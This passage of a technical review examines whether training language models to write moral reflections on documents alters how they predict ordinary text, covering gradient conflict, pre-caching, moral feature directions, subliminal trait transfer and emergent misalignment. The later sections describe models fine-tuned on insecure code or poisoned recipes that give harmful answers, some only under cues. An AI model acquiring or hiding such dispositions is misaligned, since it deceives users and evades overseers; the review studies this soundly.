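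Reflections are English prose about the document they interrupt, so they resemble another kind of English text more than another language, and a small positive cosine is the natural guess. That guess is less certain because reflections are much narrower than any of the sources in *PiKE*, and *PiKE* compared separate collections of documents rather than comments and the text surrounding them.

*TFGN* (2026) gives a second set of pretraining figures, for a model of about 398 million weights trained from scratch. The absolute cosine between Python and JavaScript code was 0.418, but the average over all pairs of subjects was 0.04. The architecture was built to learn new subjects without forgetting earlier ones, so an ordinary transformer might well show more overlap.

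Two gradients can have a positive cosine and still conflict on individual weights. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), gradients from differently worded versions of the same tasks have consistently positive and fairly high cosines, but they differ in sign for many individual weights. Noise can also pull measured cosines toward zero, so small ones may understate both conflict and agreement. In *Decentralized Instruction Tuning* (2026), a gradient averaged over 200 examples had a mean cosine of 0.847 with the gradient from 1,000 examples of the same task. If two gradients each carry independent noise of that size, a true cosine of −0.16 will be measured as about −0.16 × 0.847² = −0.11.

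### Competition for capacity

Negative transfer, in which training on one task makes a model worse at another, can also come from limited capacity. A network with a fixed number of weights can store only so much, and a new task may use some of that capacity. In multilingual models, this is called the curse of multilinguality. According to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), adding languages to a model of fixed size eventually makes them compete for parameters, and performance drops on the languages with the most data. Performance on languages with little data often improves, because the model can reuse what it learns from related languages.

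*ATLAS* (2025) quantifies this with a scaling law that separates the loss due to limited model size from the loss due to limited data. The size part scales with the number of languages to the power 0.11 and the data part to the power −0.04, so doubling the number of languages makes the size part about 8% larger and the data part about 3% smaller. Adding languages therefore does mild harm, partly offset by transfer between them.

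The curse also doesn't seem inevitable. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the capacity needed to keep a shared space of representations well organised grows only with the logarithm of the number of languages. Its experiments still find a curse in practice, which varies with data, computing power and the method of evaluation. The proof covers only how representations are arranged, so it doesn't rule out competition for the capacity to store facts.

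Reflections make up 0.55% of the training mix and take no training text away, but they could still occupy capacity. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022, limited size accounts for about 0.24 nats per token of the loss in a model with 3 billion weights. If reflections took up 0.55% of the weights, that figure would rise by about 0.0005 nats. If they used as much capacity as a second language, the *ATLAS* exponent would put the rise near 0.02 nats. The lower estimate seems more accurate, since reflections are short, repetitive and about things the model has to learn anyway.

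Reflection tokens may affect each update more than their share of the batch suggests. A batch holds roughly 10,000 of them among nearly two million tokens. If gradients from different tokens were mostly independent noise, their combined length would grow with the square root of the number of tokens, and the annotation gradient would be about √0.0055 = 7% as long as the text gradient. At a cosine of −0.1, it would then cancel about 0.7% of the progress that plain gradient descent makes on the text in that step. But the reflections all come from one generator, share one voice, and cite the same 35 articles. Their gradients probably reinforce each other more than those of random web pages do, which would make the annotation gradient longer relative to the text gradient.

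Reflections' share of the tokens that carry loss also depends on when in training they are added. When Minder and colleagues add them late, the larger model trains for 72,895 steps of 960 windows, or about 70 million windows. Annotated documents fill 51 million of these, and only their reflections carry loss. Even if ordinary text fills all the remaining windows, reflections make up about 7% of the tokens that carry loss, over ten times their share in the full run.

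Other things being equal, a larger model should have more spare capacity, and Li and colleagues describe gradient conflict as common in small language models but rare in large ones. The two model sizes that Minder and colleagues trained don't test this cleanly, because the smaller model was trained on about 59 tokens per weight and the larger on about 167. The larger model therefore had more to fit into each weight, which may be related to the capability drop in the larger models with late annotations.

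### Whether conflict means harm

A serious objection to reading much into any of these cosines comes from *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) compared PCGrad and several related methods with simply training on the sum of the losses. They used image classification and simulated robot control, gave every method the same standard regularisation, and repeated runs to measure chance variation. None of the specialised methods consistently beat plain summing. If removing conflict brings no benefit, conflict was perhaps not causing the damage. Kurin and colleagues suggest that the earlier gains came from reduced overfitting, which techniques that need less computation also provide.

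Li and colleagues found much the same in language-model pretraining, where PCGrad performed about as well as ordinary mixing. But they explain the result differently, saying that there was hardly any conflict for PCGrad to remove.

Other work casts further doubt on the link between gradient conflict and negative transfer. *Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?* (2022) calls the relationship poorly understood. *ForkMerge* (2023) finds no strong correlation between the two when an auxiliary task supports a main one, and reports that the harm can be worse when the gradients agree closely. A conflicting gradient slows learning on the main task but may also keep the model from overfitting it. The weight given to the auxiliary loss had a large effect on the outcome, and a well-chosen weight turned harm into benefit. *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*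 (2024) finds that conflict consistently made the target task harder to optimise but did not predict how well the finished model did on new examples.

That distinction matters less in pretraining. Most of these experiments train on a limited dataset many times, so a model can fit its training examples well and still do badly on new ones. When a language model makes a single pass over 500 billion tokens, almost every document is new to it. If the text loss falls more slowly, the model therefore predicts new text less well, at least until further training makes up the difference. The objection is right that a negative cosine doesn't prove lasting harm, but it doesn't follow that a developer can ignore one during pretraining.

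Multi-task researchers usually judge a method by its average performance over all tasks, but someone worried about world modelling cares only about text prediction. The text loss can rise even while the summed loss falls.

### What aligned gradients can carry in

Opposed gradients can make the model's text predictions less accurate, while aligned gradients can bring the values in the comments into those predictions, a problem that is less obvious when the text loss stays level or improves.

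Part of the reason is geometric. When the cosine between the annotation gradient and the text gradient is 0.1, a tenth of the annotation gradient's length lies along the text gradient. The component at right angles to the text gradient has 99.5% of the full length, and to first order, a step along it doesn't change the average text loss. Some of that component will affect only what the model writes after a marker, but the geometry doesn't guarantee that all of it will.

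The component that does lie along the text gradient can carry values too. War reports and reflections on them often use words such as "threat" and "danger", so training a model to comment on the rockets near Vitez could help it predict the vocabulary of many other war reports. The same update might also make it overpredict bloodshed in reports where the fighters went home. Suppose the update lowers the loss by 0.010 nats on 90% of tokens, mostly through better word choice, and raises it by 0.050 nats on the 10% that describe how events turned out. The average loss changes by 0.9 × (−0.010) + 0.1 × 0.050 = −0.004 nats. This counts as an improvement by the usual measure, even though the model has become worse at predicting outcomes.

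*Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) offers a way to detect such cancellation. It compares the net change in loss with the total movement of individual tokens:

destructive interference = 1 − |sum of the changes| / sum of the absolute changes

If four tokens change by −0.4, −0.1, +0.3 and +0.1, the net change is −0.1 and the total movement is 0.9, so the interference is 0.89. A value near 1 after a step on the annotations would mean that many text predictions moved but their average barely changed. The formula doesn't measure whether the predictions moved towards the constitution's values, so checking that requires looking at which tokens changed.

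Average loss can also be a misleading measure of ability. In the *PiKE* runs on English text, the 750-million-weight model reached a perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) of 12.8 with ordinary mixing and 13.4 with the best adaptive mixture, where lower is better. But the model trained with ordinary mixing scored lower on question answering, at 46.4% against 48.1%. PCGrad edits a gradient only when its cosine with another task's gradient is negative, so it doesn't block values that arrive through aligned gradients.

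## Whether having to predict an annotation changes how the text is encoded

A gradient angle describes a single training step, so it doesn't show what information the trained model stores as it processes a document. The continuation depends on that information, and the reflection's loss can change it because gradients flow back through the prefix keys and values that the reflection attends to. Researchers have studied the same kind of influence in models without annotations. In any text, the loss on each token trains the encodings of earlier tokens, even though they can't attend to that token.

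### Preparing for later tokens

At every position, a language model predicts the next token and computes keys and values that later positions can use. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) proposes two explanations for why these contain information useful at later positions. Under pre-caching, the model computes some features because they will help predict a later token, even though they don't help predict the next one. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the features that help predict the next token are also the ones needed at later positions, so the model doesn't have to compute anything extra.

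To continue the Vitez report, a model probably has to represent that the fighters are armed and that the army is struggling to control them. A comment on physical safety draws on the same features. If the model already computes them to continue the report, as the breadcrumbs explanation holds, training on comments would barely change how it encodes the report. The number of the constitution article that applies doesn't help continue a newspaper story, so a model that worked it out while reading the report would be pre-caching.

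The two kinds of training signal separate in the gradient. If θ_i is the copy of the weights in use at position i, and ℓ_j is the loss at position j, then

gradient = Σ_i Σ_(j ≥ i) ∂ℓ_j / ∂θ_i

The terms with j = i train each position for its own prediction. The terms with j > i train it for later predictions, and only they can reward pre-caching. Wu and colleagues delete the j > i terms in what they call myopic training. Later positions can still attend to earlier ones, but their losses no longer train the earlier hidden states. The myopia gap, the difference in loss between a myopic model and an ordinary one, estimates how much the ordinary model gains from pre-caching.

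They first tried this on a synthetic task that rewards preparation. Each position n receives a random number x_n and a switch. With the switch off, the right answer is x_n itself. With the switch on, it is

sin(10x_(n−1)) + sin(10x_(n−2)) + … + sin(10x_(n−10))

A two-layer transformer can solve this if each position computes its own sine in the first layer and later positions add up these sines in the second. No position needs its own sine for its own answer. The table shows the errors. Always answering zero gives an error of 1.26.

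| Positions with the switch on | Ordinary training | Myopic training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 10% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 30% | 0.003 | 1.03 |
| 100% | 0.007 | 1.26 |

With the switch on at 1% of positions, there is a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) that none of the next ten positions uses a given sine, yet the ordinary model still learned to compute it. Reflections interrupt about 10% of documents, at random points, so their rarity alone doesn't imply that a model won't prepare for them. But the small transformer had little else to compute, while in a language model, computation that is rarely needed competes with much that is needed often.

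### How much language models prepare

Wu and colleagues found much less pre-caching in real text. They trained the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million short passages. The ordinary model reached a loss of 3.28 nats, the myopic one 3.40, and a version that could not read earlier tokens 5.33. Reading earlier text therefore lowered the loss by 2.05 nats. Pre-caching accounted for 0.12 nats of that, or about 6%, and breadcrumbs accounted for most of the reduction.

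The gap seems to grow with model size. Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on Pythia, a family of open language models, using sizes from 14 million to 2.8 billion weights, and the gap grew with size from 70 million upwards. They started from models that were already trained because they had too little data to train the larger ones from scratch, so some of the gap may come from adapting an ordinary model to a new training rule. Still, the models trained on reflections have 1.7 and 3 billion weights, so the GPT-2 result may understate how much they prepare.

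A model can also prepare for later predictions at positions where the next token is trivial to predict. In a multiplication task, Wu and colleagues padded the numbers with zeros, which added positions that were easy to predict. Padding made the ordinary model more accurate but cut the myopic model's accuracy on pairs of five-digit numbers from 39% to 5%. Web documents also contain many easy tokens, such as the second half of a familiar name, and a model could use those positions to assess what is at stake in a document without making its next-token predictions much worse.

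Preparing for later tokens does make next-token prediction slightly worse. Wu and colleagues estimated the effect by training a second GPT-2 that read its past hidden states from the frozen ordinary model, so it could specialise entirely in the next token. Its loss was 3.26, an improvement of 0.02 nats. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, found a similar effect by another method. They inserted an extra token after every token of text and made the prediction there, leaving the original token's keys and values to serve later positions. With the same number of weights, this lowered the loss by 0.042 nats in a model with 53 million weights and by 0.068 in one with 1.7 billion. Much of the gain came from the extra computation, but a control model that had the extra step and used one position both to predict and to serve later positions still had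 a loss about 0.02 nats higher at every size.

That 0.02 nats is the increase in loss from preparing for all later text. Reflections are 0.55% of the training tokens, so their proportional share would be about 0.0001 nats. The true increase could be larger, because ordinary later text mostly needs features that the model computes anyway, while reflections may need others. The effect on average loss is probably still tiny, though particular predictions could shift more.

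### What cutting the gradient leaves open

A developer could apply the myopic cut to annotated documents by blocking gradients from the reflection's loss to the prefix's hidden states. The model would still use the prefix to predict the reflection, but that loss could no longer directly change how the prefix is encoded. Comparing this model with one trained on the same documents without the cut would isolate the pre-caching that reflections cause.

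It would not remove all of the annotations' influence on how the text is encoded, because the same weights run at every position. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, show this with an exact decomposition. They pick one hidden state and split the gradient into three parts. The direct part passes through that state to its own next-token loss, the pre-cached part passes through it to later losses, and the shared part doesn't pass through it. The shared part can still change that state, because a circuit the model learns for one position also runs at the others.

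Rofin and colleagues tested this on a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model represents the whole board, including squares that don't affect which moves are legal next. To find out why, they retrained it and added up how far each part of the gradient had pushed the weights towards representing those squares. The 95% interval for the direct part was −4.7 to 2.7, which is consistent with no contribution. It was 0.6 to 3.1 for the pre-cached part and 2.9 to 9.9 for the shared part. In this model, features with no immediate use came mainly from circuits that were useful elsewhere.

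In an annotated document, the reflection's loss can affect a prefix state through the pre-cached and shared parts. It can affect a continuation state only through the shared part, because the reflection never reads the continuation. The myopic cut would stop only the pre-cached part. In Wu and colleagues' version of the cut, later losses still train the matrices that turn earlier hidden states into keys and values, and the continuation uses those matrices too.

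The Othello result doesn't transfer directly to reflections. A model does the same kind of task at every position in a game transcript, so a circuit that helps at one move usually helps at others. But reflections follow a marker, so a model could learn to run some circuits only after that marker. These experiments can't show whether it does so for moral features.

### Labels placed after the document

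The closest published parallel to a hidden annotation is a label at the end of a document. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. In some runs, they appended metadata such as the topic or a quality score to each document and trained the model to predict it. Because the label comes after the document, the model can't use it when encoding the document's text. They then tested the models on text without labels, so apart from chance, any difference from the model trained without labels must come from how training on the labels changed the weights.

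| Appended label | Average score on nine tests |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Fine domain: free-form topic and format | 47.3% |
| Coarse quality: 3, 4 or 5 | 47.1% |
| Full web address | 46.8% |
| Fine quality: 25 to 50 | 46.8% |
| Coarse domain: 576 categories | 46.7% |

The two most helpful labels let the model match the unlabelled model's final score after 80 billion tokens, 20% fewer than the unlabelled model used. Labels that the model could use while processing the text helped more. With the web address at the start of each document, the model needed only 60 billion tokens to match that score and finished at 47.7%. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on a large language model, describes nearly the reverse of a reflection. The metadata comes before the text, so the model can use it while processing the text, and late in training the loss no longer includes the metadata.

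The gains from appended labels are small. Fan and colleagues averaged three runs for each label that beat the baseline, but apparently ran the baseline only once, so differences of 0.1 points can't be distinguished from noise. About 60% of the gain from fine domain labels comes from a single test, LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. The score there rose from 30.6% to 34.4%, while the score on Winogrande, which tests pronoun resolution, fell from 54.9% to 53.2%. When the label was the fine quality score, the average barely changed, but the result on a test of social common sense fell from 41.5% to 36.5%. If that drop is real, predicting a hidden label can hurt performance on a particular task even when the average barely changes.

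Fan and colleagues also looked for changes in the encodings. They trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's hidden states as input, to identify a document's author, topic and quality from its first hundred tokens. Probes on the unlabelled model did worst on all three. The two quality scores differ only in precision. Compared with the coarse score, the fine one made quality slightly easier to read from the hidden states but topic harder, especially in the early layers. Fan and colleagues suspect that the model specialised too much in predicting the exact score. Writing a reflection may also require fine distinctions, because the model has to choose among 35 articles and refer to details of the document.

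Someone watching the training loss might not have noticed any of this. Among the runs that beat the baseline, Fan and colleagues found no clear relation between training loss and test scores, except when the web address came at the start, which let the model copy words from it.

### A label describes and a comment judges

This comparison is open to the objection that metadata mostly describes a document, while a moral comment judges it. But the quality score is also a judgement, made by a classifier trained on a larger language model's ratings of educational value. It is the closest thing in the experiment to a value annotation, and predicting it changed the encodings. Both kinds of annotation also bring in another model's judgements. The domain labels may help partly because of what Llama 3.1 8B, which wrote them, already knew, and reflections could likewise pass on their generator's opinions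 about facts.

But a topic label helps predict the document, which a moral verdict often doesn't. A model that encodes that it is processing a medical article can predict the vocabulary better, so the text loss also rewards encoding the topic. In an opinion column about oligarchy, the columnist's view helps predict the next paragraph, but the reflection follows the constitution's view, which may be different. A model that encoded both views and kept them apart would lose little accuracy in predicting the text, but one that confused them would predict that columnists agree with the constitution.

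The two tasks also differ in when the model has to reach its verdict. A coarse quality score is one digit, so the model needs the answer almost as soon as the document ends. A reflection averages 53 tokens, and the model can work out much of its judgement while writing them. It therefore has less need to store a finished verdict in the prefix, though it still needs the facts the verdict depends on. A fairer comparison would replace each moral comment with a neutral one of similar length, as Minder and colleagues did with summaries in a small run.

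### Extra targets at every token

Multi-token prediction trains a model to predict several future tokens from each position instead of only the next one. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) explains that developers use it to encourage planning. They also use it to generate text faster. DeepSeek and Kimi have trained large models with it, though DeepSeek dropped it from a recent model. As with a reflection, the model can't see the extra targets when it predicts the next token.

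*Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (Teoh, 2026) compared ordinary models with models that also predicted three further tokens, at four sizes and on the same 31.5 billion tokens. The table converts the reported perplexities into nats.

| Weights | Perplexity, next token only | Perplexity, with extra targets | Added next-token loss | Change in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 167 million | 15.23 | 15.98 | 0.048 | −0.6 points |
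| 332 million | 13.07 | 13.60 | 0.040 | −0.4 points |
| 689 million | 11.44 | 11.83 | 0.034 | −0.3 points |
| 1.2 billion | 10.57 | 10.89 | 0.030 | +0.1 points |

The extra targets made next-token prediction worse at every size, but by less in larger models. This fits the remark in *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (2026) that the method has limited benefit for smaller models. After further training on code, the largest model with extra targets solved more programming problems than its counterpart without them. After training on mathematics, it did better on one test and worse on another.

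Teoh traces part of the damage to one component of the extra gradient. Let p be the model's early prediction of some token, q its ordinary prediction of the same token once it has read up to that point, and x the token that actually comes. The error that drives the extra training is

p − x = (p − q) + (q − x)

The first part pulls the early guess towards the better-informed one, and a step in that direction lowers the next-token loss. The second part comes largely from the text's unpredictability. It makes up about 80% of the extra gradient in the layers that both predictions share, and a step along it raises the next-token loss. When Teoh removed the second part from those layers, the smallest model recovered 4% of the lost next-token performance and the largest 47%.

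Reflections contain similar noise, because the generator could have worded each comment in many ways and the model trains on only one. Learning the exact wording could disturb the shared layers even where learning the values would not.

The extra targets also changed the output table. Teoh measured the table's effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions it uses. In the largest models, the effective rank was 496 with ordinary training and 131 with the extra targets, although average accuracy was nearly the same. The models trained on reflections have tied embeddings, meaning they use the same table for input and output, so a similar change would affect how they encode text as well as how they predict it.

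Multi-token prediction is a much stronger intervention than a reflection. Its extra loss is weighted equally with the ordinary loss and applies at nearly every token, while reflections are a tiny share of the tokens. The model must also use the hidden state at each position for several predictions, while a reflection has its own positions. The drops in performance in the table are therefore probably much larger than any that reflections cause. However, the extra targets are the document's own words, so unlike reflections they can't introduce a point of view that the document lacks.

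## Whether values and facts share internal features

Training a model on comments can affect its predictions about the world only if writing comments and predicting text rely on some of the same features. A feature is a pattern in the hidden state that represents something, such as danger or dishonesty. If the model uses the same danger feature for both tasks, training on comments can change what it predicts, whereas a model with a separate feature for each can learn to write the comments without changing its predictions.

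### Features as directions

Researchers often look for features as directions in the space of hidden states. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, with weights trained to separate, say, sentences about cruelty from sentences about kindness. A simpler method subtracts one average from another:

v = mean hidden state for set A − mean hidden state for set B

If v has length one, the dot product v · h measures how far a hidden state h lies along the direction v. Steering and ablation are two common ways to test whether this direction affects behaviour. Steering replaces h with h + αv while the model runs, and ablation replaces it with h − (v · h)v, which removes the part of h that lies along v.

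An accurate probe shows that the hidden state contains the information, but the model may never use it. Steering shows that later layers respond to the direction, though a large push can produce effects that never occur in normal use. Ablation is better evidence of use because it removes something the model computed. None of these methods shows what a direction represents. For example, cruel and kind sentences also differ in emotional tone, so a direction computed from them will mix tone with morality.

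### Moral features in models without annotations

Models develop moral features from ordinary text. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied seven pretrained models and their instruction-tuned versions, with 7 to 70 billion weights. They computed directions for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity from about 200 short scenarios each, then projected human-labelled Reddit posts onto those directions. In all 35 combinations of pretrained model and moral concern, posts about the concern scored differently from posts about social convention, by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. At the low end, the two groups overlap almost completely, so some of these directions would sort individual posts poorly.

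Instruction tuning strengthened the care direction in Llama-3.1-8B but weakened all five directions in Qwen2.5-7B. Steering along the directions shifted answers to a moral questionnaire in nearly every model, and it also shifted answers about political ideology. Moderate steering did not reduce scores on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. This is some evidence that values and facts have separate internal features, although exam questions depend less on moral judgement than predictions about people do.

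Directions for character traits also appear early. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B. They had the model continue stories about a character with the trait and stories about a character with its opposite, then took the difference between the average hidden states for each. This produced usable directions within the first 0.22% of pretraining, though humour barely emerged even by the end. The earliest directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, yet they could steer the finished assistant. The directions may form even earlier, since the method only works once the model can write coherently.

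In OLMo-3, the evil direction reached full strength after about 12 billion tokens. If the number of tokens is what matters, that is the first 2.4% of the 500-billion-token run with reflections. So for nearly all of its training, the annotated model could write moral comments by reusing features it had already learned for predicting text. Gradient descent usually adjusts an existing feature more easily than it builds a second one, so some sharing is to be expected.

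### When moral value distorts other judgements

Shared features can do harm when a model confuses two things that people keep apart. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) tested this with 17 sentences describing acts that ranged from very immoral to very moral. Each sentence had four versions with increasing numbers of grammatical errors, and four more that mentioned a background object, such as a watch, at increasing prices. Models were asked to rate the sentences for grammar or economic value. In human ratings, morality and grammar correlated at just 0.05.

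| Model | Grammar ratings: correlation with human grammar ratings | Grammar ratings: correlation with morality | Value ratings: correlation with real price | Value ratings: correlation with morality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.46 |

Qwen2.5-7B gave a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop a grammar score of −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10. The effect was mostly in one direction, as grammar and price hardly affected the moral ratings. Cho and colleagues also found the overlap between moral and other kinds of value inside pretrained models without instruction tuning.

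The results for price matter most here, because the price of a watch is a fact. However, some of the effect may come from the task, since the sentences mention the watch only in passing and a model asked for economic value might reasonably consider the kidney donation too.

Ablating the moral direction improved both kinds of rating. In Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation between value ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. But Cho and colleagues had to subtract the moral component twice, which reverses it instead of removing it. In a simple linear model, this reversal would lead to bad deeds being rated as expensive, so the improvement needs another explanation. Later layers may compute the moral signal again, with the reversed component cancelling it. The experiment is good evidence that moral information interferes with the ratings, but it is weaker evidence about how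 that interference happens.

Ablating the value directions did not change ratings of the size of animals, the temperature of American states or the wetness of weather. If annotations alter a model's factual predictions, they are therefore more likely to alter those with an evaluative side, such as whether a treatment works or a militia is disciplined, than purely descriptive ones, such as boiling points.

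### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which training a model on one kind of output can change its behaviour on another. They gave a teacher model a system prompt saying that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered the output so that only numbers remained, then used it to fine-tune a student, which started as the same model without the system prompt. After fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 nano named the owl as its favourite animal in over 60% of answers, up from 12%.

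They also proved a theorem that makes this less mysterious. Let the teacher and student start from the same weights, and let Δ be the small change that gave the teacher its trait. Let J be the matrix of how strongly each imitated output depends on each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one gradient step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

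student's step ≈ η JᵀJΔ

and the dot product of this step with the teacher's change is

Δ · (η JᵀJΔ) = η |JΔ|² ≥ 0

So the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever inputs it trains on, and moves towards it unless Δ has no effect on the outputs the student imitates. If the teacher acquired Δ by a small gradient step on some objective, the student's step will, to first order, lower that objective or leave it unchanged. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) stresses that this is a local result about the first step and does not guarantee the same for a whole training run.

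*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tracks a full training run of a small image classifier. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to recognise digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student starts from the same initial weights and learns to match only the teacher's other three outputs, on images of random noise. It still recognises 55% of real digits on average, against 10% by chance. In this design, as *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) explains, the two groups of outputs interact only through the layers they share. Comments and main text are related in a similar way, except that the comments are also conditioned on the prefix.

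The gradients for imitation and for digit recognition had a mean cosine of only 0.0075. That is about four times the typical size for two random directions in a network with 270,000 weights, and it was positive at 78% of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the aligned part of each update, the reverse of what PCGrad does, accuracy fell to 10% while imitation continued as well as before. This small alignment therefore accounted for nearly all of the transfer in this network, so a similarly small cosine between comments and text would not show that nothing was passing between them.

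### How far subliminal learning depends on the starting model

The theorem requires shared initial weights, and the early experiments mostly failed without them. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (August 2026) argues that they are necessary because the student has to trace the numbers back through the same arbitrary structure that produced them. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo showed otherwise. They tried many training settings and counted the students whose probability for the teacher's favourite animal exceeded that of every control student.

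| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures: Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between unrelated models does occur, but it is usually small. In the Pythia models, the largest transfer often came after the student had been trained long enough to damage its language modelling.

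The Qwen model that wrote the reflections did not share its starting weights with the models trained on them, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply. A developer who used an earlier version of the same model to write the comments would come closer to meeting the theorem's conditions. The reflections also state their values openly, so a model can learn those values from the text without a hidden channel. Such a channel could still matter for the generator's other beliefs or preferences.

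Much of the recent disagreement concerns how the student trains. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found the effect with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, but not with full training, which updates every weight. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) also did not find it with full training. That paper traced the effect to a single direction that the student learns from the teacher, and undoing the student's change along it removed over half of the trait. But *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data* (Feng, 2026) obtained the effect with full training by adjusting the learning rate and using up to a million examples instead of 10,000. Tang and colleagues also found it with full training. Pretraining updates every weight,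 and the larger annotated model trained on about 51 million reflections, so neither full training nor a shortage of examples would prevent transfer.

A student model can pick up a different trait from the one its teacher had. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers preferences for particular colours, cities and animals. In 75% of 900 evaluations, some other trait, often a closely related one, increased more than the teacher's own. For instance, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald. Testing an annotated model only for the exact values in its constitution could likewise miss a shift in a related value.

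### Emergent misalignment

Subliminal learning usually transfers a harmless preference, whereas emergent misalignment involves moral behaviour and, to some extent, facts. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant inserted security flaws without warning the user. The model then gave harmful answers to about 20% of a small set of questions unrelated to code. When the training prompts requested the same insecure code for a security class, the model stayed well behaved on those questions.

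Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recall in *Conditional misalignment* that models with emergent misalignment also did worse on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, than before fine-tuning, scoring 47.4%. But a low score can mean that the assistant has started to lie, not that the model has lost the facts. An assistant that lies about a drug might still predict the text of a medical textbook well.

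Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, examined the gradients behind the effect in an instruction-tuned Qwen coding model. The two datasets contain the same code answers, but the user gives an educational reason for the request in only one. Gradients from examples in the same dataset often pointed in similar directions, while those from different datasets were often orthogonal or opposed. Giordani concludes that the model learns something about intent as well as code, and that training on insecure code erodes earlier safety training.

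The opposition may be partly an artefact, because Giordani subtracted a mean from the gradients before comparing them. For example, the gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1. If the mean covered both datasets, the analysis would show that framing changes the gradient, but not that the full updates oppose each other. The erosion account also doesn't directly apply to pretraining from scratch, where there is no earlier safety training to erode.

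Later studies reproduce emergent misalignment but suggest it is more local. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how far 822 test prompts lay from the training prompts in the original model's hidden states. After fine-tuning, answers to more distant prompts tended to be less harmful, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Recasting the training data in another format, such as turning bad medical advice into code, cut misalignment by 52.5% on average. The misalignment directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, compared with −0.04 for those from medical advice and insecure code. This difference is hard to reconcile with a single direction for bad behaviour. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also predicted scores on individual questions from hidden states recorded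 before fine-tuning.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) warns about surface features. Misaligned models at first seemed to recover after only a few good examples, but a difference in response length explained most of the recovery.

If annotations behave the same way, leakage should be largest in text that resembles the annotated documents and the comments. It would affect war reports and opinion columns more than recipes or source code.

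### Facts that stay where the model learned them

Language models often learn something without generalizing it to related questions. The best-known example is the reversal curse, which Berglund and colleagues described in 2023. A model fine-tuned on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't answer when the question starts from B. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's mother 79% of the time, but could identify the celebrity from the mother's name only 33% of the time.

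Models can usually reverse a fact that appears in their prompt, but those trained only left to right are still prone to the reversal curse when their training data states a fact in only one order. Golovneva and colleagues greatly reduced the problem in 2024 by also training on reversed text.

This makes some forms of factual leakage less likely. If a reflection expresses doubt about one drug, a model may well repeat that doubt only when writing as the commentator and complete medical articles as before. But emergent misalignment is evidence that a general disposition can carry over to contexts where a single fact does not, so a broad habit of doubting medical claims would be more likely to spread.

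### Behaviour that depends on a cue

Models can also confine a disposition to one context. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were for harmless dishes without fish. The fine-tuned model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions and matched the original model on TruthfulQA. However, it gave some misaligned answers when the questions had a sea setting. For example, 8.7% of answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip.

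A similar pattern appeared when GPT-4o was trained on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of plain questions. With a system prompt that asked for answers in a coding template, the rate was 25%. The 10% of ordinary conversations was therefore enough to teach the model when not to misbehave.

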